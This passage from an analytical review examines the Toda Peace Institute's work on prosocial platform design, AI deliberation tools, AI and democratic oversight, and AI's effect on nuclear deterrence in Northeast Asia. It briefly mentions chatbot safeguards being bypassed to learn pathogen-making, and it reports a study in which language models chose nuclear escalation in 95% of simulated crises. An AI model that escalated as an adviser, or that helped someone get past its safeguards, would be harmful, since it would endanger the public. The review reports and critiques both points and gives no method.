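Most of the trial figures in the Blueprint concern the second tier. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with 26,000 participants and found that prompting people to think about accuracy reduced the misinformation they shared. Valerio Capraro and Tatiana Celadin put a similar reminder on share buttons, and participants became over 25% less likely to share fake news. OpenWeb, a company that hosts comment sections, studied its own product with 50,000 users and warned those who were about to post something offensive. Of the people it warned, 34% edited their comments, and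 54% of those made acceptable changes, or about 18% of everyone warned.

These are useful gains from a simple change, but they concern false news and rude comments, and are far from evidence that the change would reduce polarisation or killings. Schirch concedes that showing people more diverse content can backfire, and that a delay meant to slow rumours can also slow important news.

Her most serious caveat is that somebody has to decide what counts as prosocial, and an authoritarian government could use that label to justify burying criticism. Devika Malik, who reviewed technology regulation in the Global South for the institute in 2025, found that some of the countries passing such laws were also tightening control over platforms to suppress dissent. Tier 5 carries less of this risk because users would choose their own filters, though they might well choose ones that flatter them.

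### AI as a mediator

The ranking software is a form of AI, but Schirch hopes that AI can also help people reach agreement. She works on *deliberative technology*, software that lets large groups exchange views and look for common ground. On Pol.is, for example, people contribute opinions in their own words, and machine learning groups the participants by the opinions they share. The site then highlights points of consensus and disagreement. In June 2024 the institute and the Kroc Institute taught close to 50 people, including peacebuilders from Afghanistan, Myanmar and Colombia, to use such tools. Schirch also joined a research team that explored how to gather public views on the rules for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

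There is less evidence for these tools than for prompts. Davis Smith tested four of them in an October 2025 brief for the institute, listed in its *Policy Briefs on Social Media, Technology and Peacebuilding*. The participants were student volunteers, who represent a divided society poorly. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's newsletter article *AI* notes that UN consultations and national dialogues have already used AI tools, and concludes that AI can strengthen the legitimacy of peace processes. That use shows that the tools work in practice, but not that anyone trusted the outcome more.

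In another report of October 2025, Miriam Bethencourt, Grace Connors and Schirch reviewed the use of large language models to detect hate speech and write replies to it. According to the Toda Peace Institute's summary, the models had trouble with context and implied hatred, and could amplify human biases in their training data. Models have improved since then, so they may now have less trouble with context.

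The institute seems to have published no paper on AI and peacebuilding in 2026. In March the programme's newest papers were still from October 2025, though in October 2026 the institute listed projects on deliberative technology in Afghanistan and on making different tools work together. Related institutions have published more. In *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, a paper from Tønnesson's former institute in Oslo, Hegre (2026) suggests using AI to analyse risks and work through scenarios. Schirch sat on the panel that produced the International Panel on the Information Environment's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), a review of over 600 articles. The panel found that AI is used to monitor the risk of conflict and support dialogue, but also to expand repression and spy on civilians.

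### Public trust and democratic control

Two of the institute's authors have written about AI and democracy more broadly. In the *Global Outlook* commentary *Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Society*, Byrd (2023) worries mainly about trust. Don Byrd worked in and around AI for decades and co-chairs a task force at Braver Angels, which tries to reduce political division in the United States. He describes a faked video in which Hillary Clinton appears to endorse the Republican Ron DeSantis, and language models that invent research papers. He also fears that terrorists could get round a chatbot's safeguards and learn to make a pathogen.

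Byrd expects little from a pause in development, licensing or watermarks, because people with bad intentions can build their own tools. He sees more promise in regulating how content spreads, and quotes a proposal to make authors prove a claim's truth or origin before it reaches a large audience. The proposal is close to Schirch's argument about design, but it would require someone to judge truth before publication, and it would restrict honest reporters who can't reveal their sources. Byrd ultimately relies on citizens learning to meet extreme claims from the other side with scepticism instead of outrage. Byrd (2024) later wrote in *A+AI* that most of the threats he discusses can come from any algorithm, so AI may be less distinctive than his earlier title implied.

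Jordan Ryan is more concerned with what governments do with AI. His May 2025 brief begins with welfare, policing and school admissions, where officials increasingly leave decisions to software that the people affected cannot question. In Brazil, he writes, automated welfare systems excluded people entitled to help. He argues that democratic institutions let people settle conflicts without violence, so anything that weakens those institutions also endangers peace. That is plausible over the long run, but his examples mostly show unfair treatment. Myanmar is the only case where he says failing software contributed to violence, and he doesn't trace how. He cites a quarterly report on Myanmar for his claim that platforms removed evidence of abuses in Ethiopia while leaving up inflammatory posts.

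Ryan proposes five actions:

1. Set up independent bodies with the power to oversee algorithms.
2. Give citizens a part in making digital policy.
3. Teach people to judge algorithmic systems critically.
4. Enforce the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in September 2024.
5. Protect free expression, privacy and encryption online.

Ryan warns that oversight without enforcement power "risks becoming merely symbolic", yet he names no existing body that could enforce any of the five actions. The first action would create such bodies. The European Union already has something close to them. Its AI Act, which Ryan offers as a model, lets national authorities and the European Commission fine companies. Courts can enforce parts of the fifth action where a constitution or a human rights treaty protects speech and privacy, but this helps less in repressive states, where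 people need it most. Usually nobody can compel a government to deliver the citizens' assemblies or digital education it promises.

The fourth action is the weakest on this test because the Compact is not a treaty, and no court or agency can punish a state that ignores it. Ryan partly concedes this in his detailed recommendation, where he asks governments to turn the Compact and similar principles into enforceable standards, which they have not yet done. His first action has a related problem, because the governments that would have to empower an oversight body also run many of the welfare and policing systems it would investigate.

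## Nuclear risk in Northeast Asia and what AI adds to it

The institute's nuclear work follows Josei Toda's 1957 call to abolish nuclear weapons and includes papers on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). But no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, so much of the work aims to stop those states from using their weapons. Some of that effort went into agreements that did not last, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019. The programme's page, *Cooperative Security, Arms Control and Disarmament*, still describes discussions on protecting that treaty.

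AI could add to the risk of nuclear war by making a state fear for its nuclear forces or by misleading its leaders about an attack. A 2022 North Korean law shows why either would be dangerous.

### "Automatically and immediately"

North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. In *Possible Deployment of North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the institute, the German peace researcher Herbert Wulf (2022) drew attention to the law's provision for launching a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". He thought the phrase could hardly mean anything but a first strike.

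According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law calls for a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically", under a plan "decided in advance", if a hostile attack endangers the leader's command and control. Someone else would have to attack first, though perhaps only with conventional weapons, in which case North Korea would be the first to use nuclear ones. "Automatically" need not mean that a computer fires the missiles, since officers with standing orders would also fit the text. Either way, someone must judge that the leadership is under attack, and in a crisis a broken communications link might look much like the start of an attack.

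Wulf is more persuasive on why North Korea will not disarm. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and its government fell in 2011 after foreign military intervention. Ukraine gave up its weapons in return for guarantees that Russia later broke, and the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement with Iran. Wulf thinks Kim Jong-un wants North Korea to be accepted as a nuclear power outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as India is. Other states might therefore have to make painful compromises just to slow North Korea's programme. In October 2025 he wrote in the Toda Peace Institute's *Global Outlook* that Pyongyang was open to talks if the United States dropped its demand for denuclearisation.

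### Could conventional weapons replace nuclear ones?

The institute published a policy brief on technology and arms control by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann in September 2020. Its fullest treatment of how new technology affects deterrence is Report No. 204, *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, in which Sauer (2024) argues that AI, cyber attacks and hypersonic missiles make nuclear deterrence more dangerous, and that precise conventional weapons could eventually replace it.

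The danger comes from the threat to *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither gains much by firing first. Sauer expects the new technologies to threaten early-warning systems, command networks and the nuclear forces themselves. An attacker could jam a satellite, hack a network or hit a radar with a conventional missile. AI that sifts large amounts of sensor data might locate mobile launchers, and swarms of underwater drones might find submarines. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons if it waits is under *first-strike pressure*, an incentive to attack first in a crisis.

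A modest gain in tracking could matter a lot, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a state hides 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none survives is about 1%. If better sensors and software raise the attacker's odds to 95%, an average of one survives, and the chance that none survives rises to about 36%. Attacking would still be reckless, since it would fail to destroy every launcher nearly two times in three, but the defender can't be sure that the attacker sees it that way. The defender could build another 40 launchers, which would cut the chance of losing them all to about 5% but lead to an arms race.

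It is uncertain how near this is. Sauer's notes cite specialists who doubt that the oceans will become transparent. They also cite a 1995 article in which the political scientist Dan Reiter found that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Altmann told Sauer that he was less convinced that hackers could disable nuclear forces. Sauer shows that pressure to strike first could rise, but he doesn't show that leaders usually give in to it.

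Sauer proposes replacing nuclear deterrence with fast, accurate conventional missiles because he considers the threat to use them more credible. A threat to use weapons that might end civilisation is hard to believe, while a state could use conventional missiles with some restraint. These missiles can also destroy targets that once required far larger forces. By the figures Sauer cites, 4,500 American B-17 bombers in the Second World War would each have had to drop two bombs to match one bomb from an F-117 in the 1980s. He gives the example of South Korea, which, apart from American nuclear protection, relies mainly on precise conventional missiles to deter the North.

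South Korea is also the best counterexample to Sauer's argument. Its plans include a possible "decapitation" strike on the North's leadership, and the Arms Control Association reads the North's 2022 law as a warning that such a strike would not stop a nuclear response. The weapons he wants to rely on therefore seem to have given North Korea more reason to launch early. In *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, Galileo argues more generally that conventional strikes on nuclear forces undermine confidence that those forces would survive.

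Sauer answers that conventional and nuclear weapons can't become entangled in a world that has no nuclear weapons. But states would still have both kinds in service while they disarmed, and his paper doesn't cover that period. Conventional deterrence also suits states with superior conventional forces. North Korea lacks them, so it has the least reason to give up nuclear weapons and rely on conventional deterrence.

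He also disagrees with Michael Quinlan, a British defence strategist who preferred a world with nuclear weapons and no major war to one with major war and no nuclear weapons. Sauer calls this a false choice, arguing that the war in Ukraine shows major wars happen even when nuclear weapons exist. The reply only partly succeeds, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly.

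In August 2025 the institute republished a shorter commentary on drones from the website The Loop. Serim (2025), in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that drones with AI could carry nuclear warheads, deceive air defences and find targets more precisely. She thinks constant drone surveillance could also make deterrence more stable, because a state that sees an attack coming can protect its forces. However, drones that watch for incoming missiles can also watch a rival's launchers, so surveillance that reassures one state may make its rival fear a first strike. Serim warns that software could misread a rival's intentions, but she gives no case in which a drone changed a nuclear decision.

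The 2025 war between India and Pakistan may have been a partial test of whether autonomous attacks on nuclear-related infrastructure must escalate. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India carried out such attacks during the war. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. One case proves little, but this one counts against the idea that escalation is inevitable.

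The debate may also focus too much on AI. According to a summary of *Non-Nuclear Weapons for First Strike Missions*, which seems to be a Toda Peace Institute report, the debate dwells on AI, cyber, hypersonic and space systems and neglects conventional weapons already in service.

### The Geneva conference of October 2025

The institute discussed these technologies with outside experts in Geneva on 30 and 31 October 2025, at a conference it held with the Centre on Conflict, Development, and Peacebuilding. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what others said but not who said it. *Nuclear Futures* (Foedit, 2026), the institute's Report No. 266, summarises the discussion. Because the speakers are unnamed, readers cannot weigh a claim by the speaker's expertise or tell whether one participant or most of them held a view.

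Speakers at one session on technology shared Sauer's concern about second-strike forces. They added that AI, cyber and space systems affect one another, so assessing each separately would understate the risk. They also thought the debate often exaggerates AI's immediate dangers and misses subtler ones.

One such danger concerns states that could build nuclear weapons but have not done so. The speaker did not expect AI to let just anyone build a bomb. But a state with a good nuclear industry might combine 3D printing and precision engineering with AI models that anyone can download and run. It could then build a weapon faster, and inspectors would be less likely to notice. This matters in Northeast Asia because Japan and South Korea both have advanced nuclear industries. However, Foedit doesn't supply the figures needed to support this claim. If making weapons material takes most of the time,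 faster design work may shorten the whole programme only slightly.

AI could also help inspectors by combining satellite images with other data and improving the analysis of environmental samples, which inspectors check for traces of nuclear work. The speaker complained that verification is slow and underfunded while the technology moves quickly, so the benefit depends on governments paying for it.

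Another presentation proposed that states verify observable behaviour and effects instead of trying to police research. This makes sense for technology with both civilian and military uses, because inspectors could hardly examine every laboratory and company, but they can count launchers or watch a missile test. This approach is much less useful for software inside a command centre, where an update is invisible from outside and may have no visible effect until a crisis. Speakers also suggested "clubs" of states that control access to chips, computing power or space launches. These might slow the training of new models, but they could not recall models already available to download.

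### A missile warning over Korea

The Toda Peace Institute appears to have published no brief devoted to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or to cyber risks to nuclear forces. Sauer's few paragraphs come closest. His paper is the only one about new technology among the five dated October 2024 to February 2025 in its *Policy Briefs on Cooperative Security, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The best recent accounts of these risks come from outside the institute.

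In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (2026), Umi Ariga, a research fellow at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes how warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula reaches human decision-makers. Sensors in space and on the ground detect the launch. Software processes their signals and combines them into one picture, which data links carry through the command networks to the person who must respond. Since December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea have also shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time.

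AI can flag an anomaly within seconds, which should help when missile flight times are only minutes. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and analysts need four to check the data, the leader has six minutes to decide. If software checks the data in one minute, the leader has nine. Policy determines whether leaders keep the extra three minutes. Commanders might use them to verify the warning, or might plan a faster response and expect a decision sooner. Ariga fears that speed will leave less time to deliberate.

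The links create a different problem. An intruder may be able to do harm just by raising doubts about a satellite ground station's data, without destroying the station. Commanders who see a strange signal may be unable to tell whether a fault, bad weather or a cyber attack caused it. Even if they trace it to an intruder, they still have to guess the purpose, since the intruder might have been targeting conventional forces that use the same satellite. Ariga adds that quantum computers could break the encryption that protects these links.

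Engineers have plenty of data on missile launches from North Korea's frequent tests, but almost none on nuclear attacks. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies this shortage as a common concern about training AI for nuclear crises.

The shortage matters because a system's record in quiet times may be a poor guide to its performance in a crisis. As an invented example, suppose real attacks occur on 10 of every 1,000 crisis days and the software catches all of them. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days, there are about 10 false alarms, and half of all alarms are real. Now suppose exercises, moving launchers and jamming raise that rate to 5%. The software then raises about 50 false alarms, and only one alarm in six is real.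 Nobody can measure the higher rate beforehand, because there have been too few crises.

Su and colleagues recall that in 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. The case shows that false alarms are older than modern AI and that a sceptical person can catch one. But people tend to trust a system that is usually right, so they may be less likely to question its false alarms. Su and colleagues also note that it can be hard to see why an AI model reached its conclusion. They describe the fear of missing a real attack, which may push states to automate more. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack may even decide to launch on warning, before any missile lands.

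On the Korean Peninsula, the final decision could fall to one of several leaders. South Korea and Japan have no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear response would be the American president's decision, but the South Korean president could order a conventional strike on the North's launchers or leadership. If the original warning was false, that strike might set off the North's plan for automatic nuclear retaliation. In that case, AI would have helped start a nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons.

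This makes the usual picture of a rogue computer somewhat misleading. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. It discusses a widely reported King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Such simulations do matter if officials ask these models for advice, and Su and colleagues cite several other studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation. But the models in the study played leaders, and a real leader can ignore an adviser, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of the risk of war.

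Ariga finds that the new technologies worsen three existing problems in the region (speed, uncertainty and the spread of incidents from one kind of warfare to another) but do not overturn deterrence. She also sees a gap between what AI systems have demonstrated and what they do on the battlefield. She makes the modest recommendation that mid-level officials meet regularly, rehearse ambiguous incidents and agree on how to consult when a satellite or network fails. These meetings would mostly involve the United States, Japan and South Korea, but a false alarm over Korea would also require communicating with North Korea.

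### What human control would have to mean

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that Britain, France and the United States made this commitment in 2022, and that the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle in November 2024. In a May 2026 report, Russia described human judgement as decisive. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission, which is consistent with human control because AI can prepare the information on which a person decides.

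On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will remain under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not bind states. More seriously, a leader who approves a strike within three minutes because of a mistaken display would arguably meet its standard. The resolution asks states to put the principle into practice, but they have not agreed on what that requires.

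Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, made this argument on 14 July 2026 at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. His panel included Tong Zhao, who is on the Toda institute's advisory council, and Tatsujiro Suzuki, who moderated the institute's 2020 symposium on emerging weapons. The organisers listed them as representing the Carnegie Endowment and Nagasaki University, so their presence does not make this an institute event.

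The laureates and other experts issued an appeal from Rome that month, urging governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball's proposals are more specific. He would keep warning software physically separate from launch authority and forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets. Separation would prevent an accidental launch by machine, but it would not help a leader who believed a false warning. His call to move away from postures of prompt nuclear retaliation would be more useful in that case, because a leader who doesn't have to respond at once can wait to see whether anything lands. Kimball also wants states to report regularly on their use of AI and to undergo independent audits. These measures would be hard to negotiate because military secrecy protects the systems auditors would need to inspect.

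### The Tokyo workshop of September 2026

The institute's latest nuclear project deals more directly with first-strike pressure. The institute and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) held a workshop in Tokyo on 22 and 23 September 2026. The Toda Peace Institute's *Managing First-Strike Pressures, the Nuclear Taboo, and Proliferation Risks in Northeast Asia* (2026) identifies the participants only by country: Japan, South Korea, China, the United States, India and Russia. The list does not include North Korea, whose forces and doctrine were a main topic.

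New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The NPT review conference then ended without agreement for the third time in a row. A speaker in Geneva had warned that a third failure could signal a deeper breakdown. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Preventing and Managing Nuclear Risk in Northeast Asia* (2026), 70% to 77% of South Koreans support having their own nuclear weapons. In Japan, the election of Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae has reopened debate on the country's promise not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. Participants in Geneva had thought that South Korea might be the first to move towards nuclear weapons, or towards sharing American ones, and that Japan might follow.

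The project is to produce six to eight papers and a final report with policy recommendations, including on whether no-first-use promises could reduce the pressure to strike early. China's experience suggests that such a promise does little if rivals doubt it, and the organisers say that China's commitment is increasingly in question. By mid-November the institute had published no findings or proposals from the workshop. APLN's *Managing First-Strike Pressures, the Nuclear Taboo, and Proliferation Risks in Northeast Asia* (2026) says that a Toda grant pays for the project, so any joint conclusions will not be independent support for the institute's views.

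Neither organisation's description of the project mentions AI. Sethi's policy brief for APLN, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, sets out four ways military AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, but nothing connects the brief with the Toda project.
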